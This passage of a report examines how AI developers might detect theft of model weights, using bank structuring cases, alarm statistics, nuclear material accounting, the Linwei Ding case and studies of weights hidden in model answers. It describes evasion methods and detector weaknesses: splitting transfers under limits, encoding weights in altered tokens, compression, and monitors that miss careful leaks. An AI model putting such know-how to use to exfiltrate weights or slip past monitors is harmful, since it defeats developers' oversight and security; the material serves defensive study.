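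The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, reviewed a random sample of these cases in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). TIGTA could determine the source of the money in 278 of them. In 252 of those (91%), it found no evidence that the money came from crime or that the owner had used it for any crime other than the alleged structuring. Most of the 252 cases involved businesses that handle cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations.

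The 91% is a share of cases, not of money. TIGTA reported that the government kept $17.1 million in the 231 cases where the money came from a lawful source and investigators had not established a tax violation.

Structuring is a crime even when the money was earned legally. In 141 of the 229 interviews that TIGTA examined, the owner knew about the reporting form and admitted keeping transactions below $10,000, which may well be structuring. But in 54 cases, owners gave reasonable explanations, such as insurance that limited how much cash they could carry. In 43 of these, TIGTA found no evidence that investigators had considered the explanation.

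Investigators justified the seizures mainly with patterns in the bank records. Of 235 sets of documents, 209 listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, and 203 listed transactions on consecutive days. In 68 sets, some transactions exceeded $10,000, which is odd for someone trying to avoid reports. Only six sets included an interview with the owner from before the seizure. The IRS said that warning owners could give them time to move the money. But this meant the judges who approved the warrants had little chance to hear an innocent explanation. Only one of the 252 owners took the case as far as a judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

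In October 2014 the IRS stopped seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. The number of investigations involving civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in 2015. Members of Congress wanted a firmer limit and reintroduced the RESPECT Act in April 2017 (Money Laundering News, 2017). Congress enacted the bill's main protections in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or if someone structured it to conceal another crime. Owners can also ask for a prompt court hearing. Structuring is still illegal, and the limit on seizures applies only to the IRS.

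Like a bank, an AI developer risks warning a suspect if it acts early and being too late if it waits. But pausing an employee's access for a few hours does far less harm than depriving a business of its working capital for months.

### One theft in 730,000 transfers

In the invented case, 100 of the year's 730,000 transfers are part of the theft. A detector that catches 80% of them and has a false-positive rate of 1% would raise 80 correct alarms and 7,299 false ones, so 1.1% of its 7,379 alarms would be correct.

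That is about 20 alarms a day, nearly all of them false. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would cut the false alarms to 730 and raise precision to 9.9%, if the detector still caught 80 theft transfers. A stricter detector usually catches fewer, and if it caught 50, precision would be 6.4%.

A second signal can help more. Suppose the developer also checks whether the destination is unusual, with the same 80% and 1% rates. If the two signals are independent and an alarm requires both, 64 theft transfers and about 73 innocent ones remain, for a precision of 47%. If the signals are not independent, most of this gain disappears. A researcher who starts a new project may move more data than usual and send it somewhere new, which sets off both signals. If half the first detector's false alarms also trigger the second, about 3,650 remain and precision is only 1.7%.

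Software can also group alarms into cases. Suppose 300 accounts share the innocent transfers evenly, false alarms occur at random, and the software opens at most one case per account per week. Over the year, it would open about 5,850 innocent cases and 20 for the thieves' accounts. Reviewers would have about a fifth fewer items to open, but only 0.3% of the cases would involve theft. Grouping helps much more if the software opens a case only after three alarms. It would then open about 19 of the 20 theft cases and about 180 innocent ones.

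| Setting | Correct | False | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 80 alarms | 7,299 alarms | 1.1% |
| False-positive rate of 0.1% | 80 alarms | 730 alarms | 9.9% |
| False-positive rate of 0.1%, half the theft transfers caught | 50 alarms | 730 alarms | 6.4% |
| Second independent signal required | 64 alarms | 73 alarms | 47% |
| Three alarms per account in a week | 19 cases | About 180 cases | About 10% |

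Grouping alarms by checkpoint would make this theft stand out even more. If staff use ten checkpoints equally, each gets about 14 false alarms a week and would almost never exceed 30 by chance. In the week of the theft, the stolen checkpoint would have about 94 alarms. But when a team finishes a new model, many people copy the same checkpoint for legitimate reasons, which could cause a similar jump.

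Cases can also become too large to be useful. One bank told GAO about cash reports that named more than 750 parties, and officials said large combined reports can mix unrelated transactions and make the money harder to trace. A case that contains every alarm about a popular checkpoint would have the same problem unless the software showed which transfers had something in common.

All these figures assume that alarms are independent and that the developer judges each week separately. Tests designed to control false alarms over a long period need more careful calculations.

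### What a developer would pay

At the banks' rough figure of 50 minutes per alert, 7,379 alarms a year would take about 6,300 hours to review, or the work of three to four full-time reviewers. These reviewers would be expensive because they would need to understand AI research well enough to recognise normal work. They would also need access to sensitive logs, so each one would be another insider the developer has to trust.

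Delays to research could cost more than the reviews. If every false alarm holds up a transfer for two hours, researchers lose up to 14,600 hours a year waiting, or about 49 hours per account. Some could do other work in the meantime, but a stalled transfer can still leave expensive chips idle. Researchers who expect delays may also start keeping private copies of checkpoints to avoid asking for them again, which would make the weights harder to protect.

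With 300 accounts, each would set off about 24 false alarms a year on average, or about two a month. Most would fall on people whose legitimate work looks unusual, such as engineers who move checkpoints between data centres or staff who work at night. A polite question twice a month is tolerable, but an accusation is not, and a colleague who learns that someone is under investigation may not forget it after the reviewer closes the case.

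Reducing false alarms can require closer monitoring of staff. To check whether a transfer fits a person's project, location and working hours, the developer has to collect records of all three, which may reduce staff privacy. A developer can limit this by first checking records of the weights and their destinations, and opening records about a person only when the first check doesn't explain the transfer.

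Finally, reviewers may stop paying attention. Someone who closed every alarm in the example without reading it would be right 98.9% of the time. The problem is extreme for bank staff who check payments and customers against sanctions lists. The banks in the 2018 survey reported a median true-match rate of 0.00004%, or four in 10 million. To measure attention, a developer can run authorised test transfers that resemble a theft and count how many the reviewers catch, rather than rely on the share of decisions that turn out to be correct.

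### Where to set the alarm

A developer may have reason to accept far more false alarms than a bank. A missed cash deposit might hide a few thousand dollars, whereas a stolen checkpoint could be worth tens of millions and might also help someone cause serious harm. A developer's alarms can therefore be worth checking even if 99 in 100 are false.

A rough calculation supports this. At $100 an hour, the reviews and delays in the example would cost about $2.1 million a year. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. If a theft caused a loss of that size, the alarms would pay for themselves if they had at least a 2.7% chance each year of stopping a theft that would otherwise succeed, which averages to one theft stopped about every 37 years. The commercial loss could be smaller, because the developer would still have its own copy. If the model could help someone build a weapon,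 the total loss could be far larger.

But this argument does not justify making the alarm ever more sensitive. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the developer would get about 200 false alarms a day and pay ten times as much. It might catch 95 of the 100 theft transfers, up from 80. The extra 15 would add very little because reviewers already have 80 chances to notice the same theft, and with ten times as many false alarms, reviewers would be more likely to miss each one.

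Because a split theft gives a detector many chances to catch it, a developer could even use an alarm that flags fewer transfers. A detector that caught only 10% of theft transfers but had a false-positive rate of 0.01% would raise about 73 false alarms a year, and the chance that it missed all 100 theft transfers would be about 0.003%. On average, the first correct alarm would come at the tenth transfer, which would bring the total taken to 100 GB of the 1,000 GB checkpoint.

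This calculation holds only if each transfer has an independent chance of being detected. If the thieves' transfers all look like ordinary work, the detector may miss every one for the same reason. The developer would then gain more from adding a different kind of signal than from using a looser setting. The theft of a key, or of a whole checkpoint at once, may give the detector only one chance, so alarms for those events should be more sensitive.

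The developer can require stronger evidence for more serious responses. A weak signal can trigger an automatic check for a project record and an approved destination, which costs almost nothing and doesn't disturb anyone. If doubt remains, a reviewer can ask the employee. Pausing access should require stronger evidence, such as several alarms about the same checkpoint, unless the last pieces of the weights could leave during the delay. Suspension or dismissal should require a full investigation in which the employee can respond.

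The number of alarms reviewers can handle also matters. If a team can properly examine ten alarms a day, the developer should send it the ten most serious, giving more weight to those involving the most capable models. If serious alarms regularly go unread, the harm a theft could do is a reason to hire more reviewers or find a better signal, but not to lower the alarm threshold, which would only add alarms the team has no time to review.

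## Adding up weak evidence over weeks and months

A thief who takes the weights out gradually over several months may never make any single day or week look unusual. To catch this, the developer has to combine weak evidence from many days. It also has to keep checking the combined evidence, because it can't know when a theft will start. Repeated checking raises the chance of a false alarm, and statisticians have developed tests that account for this.

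### Why a daily check eventually raises a false alarm

Suppose a developer sets an alarm level that innocent traffic exceeds on 1% of days. If the days are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n innocent days is 1 − 0.99^n, which reaches 50% after 69 days and 97% after a year. Raising the level so that innocent traffic exceeds it on only 0.01% of days would cut the yearly probability to about 4%, but the alarm would then miss a thief who takes a little each day.

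An analyst who repeatedly checks the running total of traffic against an ordinary statistical limit will get too many false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate for a single check has a rate of about 19% if the analyst checks after each of ten equal batches of data. The rate approaches 100% as the checks continue, because the total for innocent traffic drifts by chance and each check could catch it above the limit.

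In a sequential test, the analyst sets the alarm level to account for repeated checks of the data as it accumulates. Some sequential tests make false alarms rare on average, while others limit the probability that one ever happens.

### The cumulative-sum rule

The British statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) rule in 1954, for factories that wanted to notice when a production process had drifted. After each observation x, the analyst updates a running sum S:

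new S = max(0, old S + x − k).

The alarm goes off when the sum S reaches a level h. The reference value k usually lies halfway between the normal average and the average the analyst wants to detect. Normal observations are mostly below k, so they pull S back toward zero, while a lasting increase pushes it up. Because S can't fall below zero, a long quiet period before a theft doesn't delay the alarm.

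In a slower version of the hypothetical theft, the thief takes 10 GB a day of a 1,000 GB checkpoint and needs 100 days to finish. Staff normally copy an average of 40 GB of this checkpoint a day, with a standard deviation of 10 GB. The developer sets k at 45 GB and h at 40 GB, and the theft begins on day 5.

| Day | GB copied | GB minus 45 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 51 | +6 | 6 |
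| 3 | 38 | −7 | 0 |
| 4 | 44 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 52 | +7 | 7 |
| 6 | 47 | +2 | 9 |
| 7 | 58 | +13 | 22 |
| 8 | 43 | −2 | 20 |
| 9 | 55 | +10 | 30 |
| 10 | 57 | +12 | 42 |

The alarm goes off on day 10, when the thief has taken 60 GB. Even the busiest day is less than two standard deviations above the normal average, so no single day stands out.

Standard statistical tables give the average delay before an alarm, assuming that daily totals are independent and follow a normal distribution:

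| Theft per day | Days to alarm, h = 40 | Taken by then | Days to alarm, h = 50 | Taken by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 168 | – | 465 | – |
| 2.5 GB | 74 | 186 GB | 139 | 348 GB |
| 5 GB | 27 | 133 GB | 38 | 190 GB |
| 10 GB | 8.4 | 84 GB | 10.4 | 104 GB |

By comparison, a fixed daily alarm at 70 GB would take 44 days on average to catch the thief who takes 10 GB a day, by which time 440 GB would be gone. It would raise fewer false alarms, about one every two years.

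The "None" row shows that CUSUM also raises false alarms eventually. Raising h from 40 to 50 makes them nearly three times rarer, but it delays detection by two days for the fastest thief in the table and by 65 days for the slowest. False alarms also increase in proportion to the number of sums. A developer that keeps a separate sum for each of 300 accounts, with h at five standard deviations, would have to review a false alarm about every day and a half.

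Detection would probably work less well on real traffic than the table suggests, because the burst of copying after a team finishes a model looks just like a lasting increase. The developer would have to adjust k for such bursts or accept an alarm each time.

### Nuclear material accounting

Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert plutonium or enriched uranium to weapons. It distinguishes abrupt diversion, where someone removes a significant quantity in a short time, from protracted diversion, where someone removes it in small amounts. For plutonium, a significant quantity is 8 kg, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb.

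At the end of each accounting period, the plant's operator measures the stock and calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is almost never zero, because scales and chemical analyses have errors and some material sticks to pipes. The inspectors have to decide whether a positive MUF is larger than measurement error can explain.

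At reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, the IAEA expects a plutonium measurement error of about 1% of the amount processed. A large plant might process 8,000 kg a year, so the standard deviation of its yearly material unaccounted for (MUF) would be about 80 kg. A loss of 8 kg is a tenth of that, so inspectors who accept a 5% chance of a false alarm have only about a 6% chance of detecting it.

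Monthly accounting makes an abrupt diversion easier to detect. The plant processes about 667 kg a month, so the standard deviation falls to 6.7 kg and the chance of detecting 8 kg taken in one month rises to about 33%. But if the thief takes 0.67 kg a month for a year, the chance of detection each month is again about 6%. Twelve monthly checks at the 5% level would also give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm.

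Adding up the twelve monthly results helps only if the errors are random. Random errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum would be about 23 kg and the chance of detection about 10%. If a scale always reads 1% too high, its errors accumulate, and the total is no more informative than a single yearly balance. A developer that adds up small discrepancies in network traffic would face the same problem if its meters were biased.

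In the 1980s, safeguards researchers proposed more frequent balances and applied Page's rule to the results. January's closing stock is February's opening stock, so an error in measuring it raises MUF in one month and lowers it in the other, and the researchers had to correct for this. Accounting is still too imprecise to protect a large plant by itself, so the IAEA also relies on seals and cameras.

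Inventory checks can detect plutonium theft because the stolen material is missing from the plant, but they don't work for model weights. Someone who copies a 1,000 GB checkpoint leaves all 1,000 GB in place, so even hourly checks would not reveal the theft.

A developer can still measure the data that crosses its network boundary and subtract the logged transfers. A lasting surplus would suggest that unlogged data is leaving, and the developer could add up the daily surplus with CUSUM. However, this would not catch a thief who uses permitted transfers. In the invented case, the log contains all 100 transfers, so the surplus would be zero.

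### Replaying a model's answers

A balance of flows also misses weights hidden in a model's answers, which are permitted traffic that a company can't block without closing its service. An intruder who controls the server could alter the answers to carry pieces of the weights to an accomplice posing as a customer, and the text might look ordinary to a reader.

Inference verification tests whether an answer came from the model. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second server with the same model, request and seed should therefore pick the same tokens. Rinberg and colleagues propose that a trusted server replay a random sample of logged requests and compare its tokens with those the customer received.

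Replaying an answer takes less time than writing it because the trusted server already has the whole text and can check every position in one pass. This typically processes tokens three to ten times faster than generating them one by one. The server can also check a random sample instead of every answer. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one.

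Honest servers do not match perfectly, because chips add numbers in varying orders and round them slightly differently. If two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed. They merged the answers into a tree that branched wherever two answers diverged, and about 5% of its points had branches. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own system, only 0.2% of points had branches.

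A leak can escape detection only by staying within the differences that occur without one, so the team can calculate the most that could leak undetected. Nothing can leak at a position where the verifier would accept only one token, and the more tokens it would accept, the more information could leak there.

The team tested Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 500 prompts from real conversations. The limit of 0.5% of outgoing traffic, and the 200-fold slowdown that follows from it, come from the tests of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

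The paper is inconsistent about the false-positive rate at this setting. The abstract puts it below 10^−2, or 1%, but the introduction gives 10^−2 percent, or 0.01%. The results section plots the false-positive rate against the possible leak instead of giving a single figure, so it doesn't show which is correct. A similar chart in the appendix gives the rate in percent, so the abstract may be missing a percent sign.

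The difference matters because the rate applies to each token. If errors are independent, a 1% rate would flag at least one token in 98% of honest 400-token answers. A 0.01% rate would flag one in about 4% of them. For a company that sends a million such answers a day, that is still tens of thousands of flagged answers daily. A single flagged token is therefore too weak as evidence to justify an alarm, and the developer needs a sound way to combine the evidence from many answers.

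The method also assumes that the intruder does not control the trusted server, alter the logs, choose the random numbers or predict which answers the server will replay. The limit on the leak applies only to the text of the answers, not to a checkpoint that an employee copies from a development machine.

### The e-process

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) combines the evidence using an e-process, a running score that starts at 1 and changes after every response. The monitor checks each response for a token that differs from the expected one even though the expected one led the runner-up by at least a set margin. Rounding often swaps nearly tied tokens but rarely overturns a clear lead.

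Before monitoring starts, the team estimates how often innocent responses trigger the event. They use a cautious upper estimate, q. After each response, they update the score M:

new M = old M × (1 + λ(A − q)).

A is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The number λ is called the bet, and the monitor has to choose it before checking the response. For innocent responses, the average multiplier is 1 if they trigger the event with probability q, as in a fair game, and at most 1 if they trigger it less often.

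A gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair games and can't go into debt has at most a 1-in-200 chance of ever reaching $200. M follows the same mathematics, known as Ville's inequality. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues raise the alarm when M reaches 200, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 0.5%. They allow another 0.5% for the possibility that they have underestimated q, for a total of 1%. The 1% limit applies to the whole period of monitoring, even if monitoring never ends.

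Suppose q is 0.1 and the bet is 5. An event multiplies the score by 1 + 5 × 0.9 = 5.5, and a response without one multiplies it by 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Four events in a row raise the score from 1 to 5.5, 30, 166 and then 915, so it crosses 200 on the fourth event.

Given enough time, four innocent responses in a row will each trigger the event by chance. They usually won't cause an alarm, because earlier responses will have lowered the score, M. After ten responses without an event, M is about 0.001, and four events then raise it only to 0.9.

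Unlike the monitor in this example, the team's monitor uses seven margins, each with its own score, and raises the alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. If six of the scores were close to zero, the seventh would have to reach 1,400, which would take a fifth event in the example. The monitor also adjusts each bet according to earlier responses and sets it to zero unless the event rate estimated from them is above q. This keeps the score from shrinking toward zero while the traffic is legitimate.

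However, the adjustment could make the monitor slow to detect a leak that starts late. Suppose an event has a q of 10%, and 5% of the first 10,000 responses trigger it innocently. If a leak then raises the rate to 40%, the overall rate would not exceed 10% until about 1,670 more responses had passed, and the bet would stay at zero until then. The experiments could not show this delay because their simulated leaks began with the first response.

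CUSUM does not have this problem because its sum never falls below zero. A developer could also restart the e-process regularly, but each restart could raise the chance of a false alarm by as much as 0.5 percentage points. Weekly restarts could bring that chance to as much as 26% in a year. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues mention related work that uses restarted e-processes to detect sudden changes.

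### How the e-process performed

The team tested the monitor on four models at three leak rates, against two simulated attackers. The weaker attacker does not know the seed, so it can't tell which tokens the verifier expects. The stronger one knows the seed and can make its changes look more like rounding differences. For each setting, the team drew 1,000 sequences of 250 responses from a pool of 250 and recorded whether and when the alarm went off.

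| Model | Weaker attacker: median responses before alarm | Stronger attacker caught, lowest leak rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The monitor caught the weaker attacker in every sequence and never raised an alarm on innocent responses. It never raised an alarm on the stronger attacker in six of the 12 settings. The sequences for each setting came from the same 250 responses, so they show that order made little difference, but not how much results would vary in another deployment.

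Detection depended heavily on how noisy the model was. The share of innocent responses with at least one mismatch ranged from 41% to 87% across models. OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B had more innocent mismatches with wide margins than the other two, so their values of q were higher and a careful leak was barely distinguishable from innocent responses. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, but the team warns that four models are too few to show that this design caused the difference.

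The undetected leaks were very slow, at most about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, leaking a 1 TB checkpoint would take roughly 260 trillion tokens. A company that sends out 1,000 GB of text a day, at about four bytes per token, would need nearly three years to send that many, even if every answer leaked part of the checkpoint. By then, at the pace of progress that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues measured, training an equal model would take about 5% of the original computation. A short secret, such as a key, could leak much sooner.

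For comparison, the team tried a fixed alarm that went off at the first token that the scoring rule of Rinberg and colleagues classed as dangerous. It went off in at least 98% of innocent sequences and in none of the weaker attacker's. The rule classes only very unlikely tokens as dangerous, and rounding differences occasionally produced such tokens while the simulated leak did not. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Rinberg's team, who had left security staff to decide how to combine tokens. But it shows that even a rare per-token error can make a false alarm nearly certain over a whole sequence.

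The 1% guarantee holds only while the mix of customer requests, the model, the hardware and the software stay the same as during calibration. If a software update doubled the innocent event rate from 10% to 20%, a monitor still calibrated to 10% could raise a false alarm after about 120 responses. The developer would have to recalibrate after every such update, using responses from a server it knows to be clean. If the leak were already under way during calibration, the monitor's baseline would include it as normal activity.

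Calibration also limits how small a leak the monitor can detect. The team used 125 responses to estimate each q. Even if none of them triggered an event, the cautious estimate would be 5.6%, so the monitor would miss a leak that raised the rate from zero to 5%. With 10,000 clean responses and no events, the estimate would fall below 0.1%. A developer can therefore improve detection with little effort by collecting more calibration data.

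### Eleven months of uploads at Google

The same method could in principle combine evidence from logs of employees' file transfers. It could be tried on the well-documented case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who copied confidential files from Google for almost a year. He took technical documents about chips and data-centre systems, not model weights.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Google monitored and logged certain data transfers to and from its network, including employees' transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. Every device had to identify itself before it could connect. Google also kept badge records, internet addresses and login records in a database, which software and analysts regularly searched for signs of malicious activity.

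Prosecutors alleged that Ding periodically uploaded files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The indictment cited more than 500 files, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan* later cited more than 1,000.

The first upload Google noticed was one that Ding made to a different personal account on 2 December 2023. When an investigator questioned him on 8 December, he said he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but didn't mention the earlier uploads. Around 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. It then locked his laptop, searched his network activity history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, the earliest of which was 19 months old.

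The company therefore had the records it needed to find the theft, but nobody had searched them in the right way. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so the download came after the interview. A search of his full history on 8 December might have exposed the earlier uploads before he made that copy. A developer that finds one suspicious transfer should search the person's whole history the same day.

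In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He upheld the trade-secret counts. By October Ding was appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). That month the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

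Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the August ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Slow theft can evidently go unnoticed for a long time even when the thief is not especially skilful.

An e-process might have caught Ding much earlier, depending on how unusual his uploads were. Suppose innocent employees upload work files to a personal account in 1% of weeks. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues would then allow a bet of at most 50. With that bet, a week with an upload multiplies the score by 50.5 and a week without one halves it. If Ding had uploaded files one week in four, starting in the first week, the score would have crossed 200 in the fifth week, in June 2022.

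With an innocent rate of 10%, the alarm would have come too late to stop most of the uploads. Even with the best constant bet, the score would not have crossed 200 until the 49th week, in late April 2023, a week before the uploads ended. According to the indictment, the way Ding copied the files helped him avoid immediate detection, so the software may not have recognised them as confidential. A monitor might then have had to count all uploads to personal accounts, which innocent employees make more often.

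Watching more people requires a higher alarm level, but the delay in detection grows slowly. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 100,000 employees at 0.5%, a company would raise the level from 200 to 20 million. With a 1% innocent rate, the pattern of one week in four would cross that level in the 29th week, in early December 2022, five months before Ding's uploads ended.

Calibration is again the weak point. The guarantee holds only if each innocent employee's chance of an upload stays at or below 1% every week, whatever that person did before. An average of 1% isn't enough, because a few people may upload files every week for good reasons, and their scores would climb just as a thief's would. A company would need separate rates for different kinds of work, or an approved list of routine uploads that the monitor excludes.

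## Applying these methods to weight shards

A checkpoint's metadata lists every shard, so a developer with good logs can work out how much of a model a thief has taken and how much the thief still needs. An analyst could count the files that Linwei Ding uploaded from Google but could not tell how close he was to finishing, because the files were not parts of one fixed set.

### Shard coverage

Cash is interchangeable, so a bank cannot tell from two cash deposits alone whether they came from one larger sum, or how much of that sum has yet to be deposited.

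Each shard has its own name and hash, so a log can show that two transfers carried different pieces of the same model. The developer also knows how many pieces there are, and a thief needs most of them, because a model missing a large part of its weights is worth much less. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes this without testing it, so a developer shouldn't count on the last few shards being essential.

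The developer can use these properties to measure coverage, the share of a checkpoint's distinct shards that have left the approved systems:

coverage = distinct shards that have left / all shards in the checkpoint.

Suppose the 20 accounts in the invented case send their shards to places the developer has never approved. The first transfer contains two of the 200 shards, so coverage is 1%. Coverage reaches 20% by the end of the first day and 100% by the end of the fifth, although no single account exceeds 5%. If the developer opens a review when a checkpoint's coverage reaches 5%, the review starts at the fifth transfer of the first day, after 50 GB has left. In the slower version of the theft, at 10 GB a day, the review starts on the fifth day, also after 50 GB has left.

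Repeated copies of a shard don't raise coverage. If 50 researchers download the same shard to test a script, together they add only 0.5%. The record takes one bit per shard, or 25 bytes for the whole checkpoint, so even a developer that deletes log entries after 30 days can keep it for as long as the model is worth protecting.

Coverage is only as accurate as the register of approved systems. For example, staff might use ten checkpoints equally, with each legitimate transfer carrying two random shards and one transfer in 1,000 going to a legitimate machine that nobody has registered. These errors alone would push every checkpoint's coverage past 5% in less than a month and to about half in a year. Analysts therefore have to check unregistered destinations promptly and remove a transfer from the count once they find that its copy is somewhere acceptable.

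### Counting by person, device, destination and checkpoint

Thieves already split ordinary data to stay under transfer alerts. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Transfer Size Limits* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists 21 groups, campaigns and tools that have limited the size or speed of their transfers. Microsoft's *Data transfer size limits* describes the same technique in a catalogue of threats to cloud storage. Neither entry mentions model weights.

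A developer can add the pieces up in several ways, and legitimate work floods each count differently:

| What the developer adds up | Largest total in the invented theft | Legitimate work that floods the count |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 50 GB | Evaluation copies; backups and training jobs under one service account |
| One device | 50 GB if each thief uses one machine, 10 GB if each uses five | Restarted training jobs; new servers |
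| One destination | 1,000 GB if the thieves share one, 50 GB if each has their own | Backups; new deployments |
| One checkpoint | 1,000 GB | All of these, especially after a release |

When a training job crashes, the restart loads the latest checkpoint onto all the machines in the job. RAND recommends regular backups of weights in its list of controls, and a full backup copies every shard. Researchers copy whole checkpoints to other machines to evaluate them. A new deployment can involve even more data. If 50 servers each load the 1,000 GB checkpoint, they read 50,000 GB in total, and the hypothetical theft would add only 2% to that.

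The total in gigabytes for each checkpoint therefore mostly reflects the work schedule. Coverage is more useful because it excludes copies sent to approved systems. The count by destination is also a strong sign of theft if the thieves share a destination, since there are few innocent reasons for an entire checkpoint to arrive at an unknown address.

Commercial software already adds up transfers by person. Microsoft's *Create and manage insider risk management policies* describes a feature that compares what each user has sent out through several channels with the organisation's norm over the past 30 days. The feature can also compare users with peers who use the same document sites, work in the same part of the organisation or have similar job titles. One of its intended targets is a departing employee who removes data slowly over several days.

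In the invented case, this feature would flag an account only if 50 GB were unusual for its peers. If all 20 accounts belonged to one team of 25, those accounts would make up most of the peer group and largely determine what was normal. Microsoft describes totals for each user but no total across users.

To reduce unnecessary alerts, Microsoft (2024) stopped the feature from scoring activity that it had already detected. But a developer should keep counting previously detected shards toward coverage, because those shards have still left even if an analyst has already seen the alert.

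Regular transfers are another possible sign of theft. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Data Transfer Size Limits and Chunked Exfiltration* (2025) recommends looking for programs that repeatedly send similar amounts of data at even intervals. Each defender sets the tolerance, such as a 5% difference in size. This works less well for weights because the shards of a checkpoint are often about the same size, so legitimate transfers look just as uniform.

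### Cumulative egress limits

If a system lets out at most R gigabytes a day, a thief needs at least S/R days to remove S gigabytes:

time ≥ S / R.

With a limit of 2 GB a day, removing the 1,000 GB checkpoint takes at least 500 days. Using more people or devices doesn't shorten this, provided the limit applies to all outbound data combined.

An intruder on a server that answers customers usually can't use all the permitted traffic, because most of it consists of real answers. Brown and colleagues estimate how much of the traffic an intruder could control and apply the estimate to a 3,600 GB model. Their figures imply that stealing the model without compression would take about 6,000 days if the service produces only text, but about 118 days if each user also receives one image a day. To slow such a theft, a developer can generate images, sound and video on separate machines and limit what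 the language model's servers may send to those machines.

Brown and colleagues also assume a fixed probability p of detecting the theft on any given day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. With their value of 0.1%, the 118-day theft would succeed about 89% of the time. Raising p to 1% would cut that to 31%. An egress limit slows the theft, which gives even a mediocre detector more days to catch it. This simple model leaves out the likelihood that a thief who moves more data is easier to notice.

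Compression can shorten these times considerably, in some cases from months to days, according to Brown and colleagues. A developer should therefore base the limit on the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief rather than the size of the files. For illustration, if such a copy were a tenth of the original size, the security team would have to lower the limit from 2 GB to 0.2 GB a day to keep the 500-day minimum.

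A daily limit still lets the whole model out eventually. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a stricter limit on all the data that the servers may send out over the model's lifetime. Redwood Research argues that a leading model's total output may not be much larger than the model itself, because a developer that expected far more use would probably spend more on training a better model.

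The post describes a future model of 100,000 GB that writes a short book for each of the world's eight billion people. If the developer could compress the books to 0.1 bits per token, they would total about 10,000 GB, a tenth of the model's size. In a small experiment, compression got below 1 bit per token, but 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would be as large as the model, so a cap that allowed them would also allow the theft of a complete copy.

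Even then, a thief would have to take over nearly all the outgoing traffic, which customers would probably notice. The post's author, who is not a security expert, gave a 25% chance that a cap could fairly cheaply stop every theft except physical removal, and about a 60% chance that upload limits and compression would at least be a useful defence.

Because the cap depends on an accurate count, Redwood Research recommends several independent meters on the outgoing cables, some built from different hardware. Compromising a single meter would then not be enough to hide a theft. The cap would not stop an intruder from running the model inside the data centre.

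### Matching shards by their hashes

Egress limits are based on the volume of outgoing data and do not identify its contents. A filter at the network boundary can hash each outgoing file and check the hash against a list of the checkpoint's shard hashes, which the developer should sign to prevent tampering. A match is close to proof that the file is a shard, since two different files almost never have the same hash. But changing a single byte of a shard changes its hash, so the filter would miss an altered shard.

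Hashing smaller blocks makes matching less fragile, because a change to one block leaves the others recognisable. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, compared block sizes on 1,742 public models. They wanted to save storage space, so they measured how much of the data was repeated. The last two columns apply their average block sizes and speeds to the invented checkpoint:

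| What the software hashes | Average size | Repeated data found | Hashes for 1,000 GB | Time for 1,000 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 3,717 MB | 3.8% | 200 (5 GB shards) | 3 minutes |
| Layers of the network | 306 MB | 7.5% | About 3,300 | 13 minutes |
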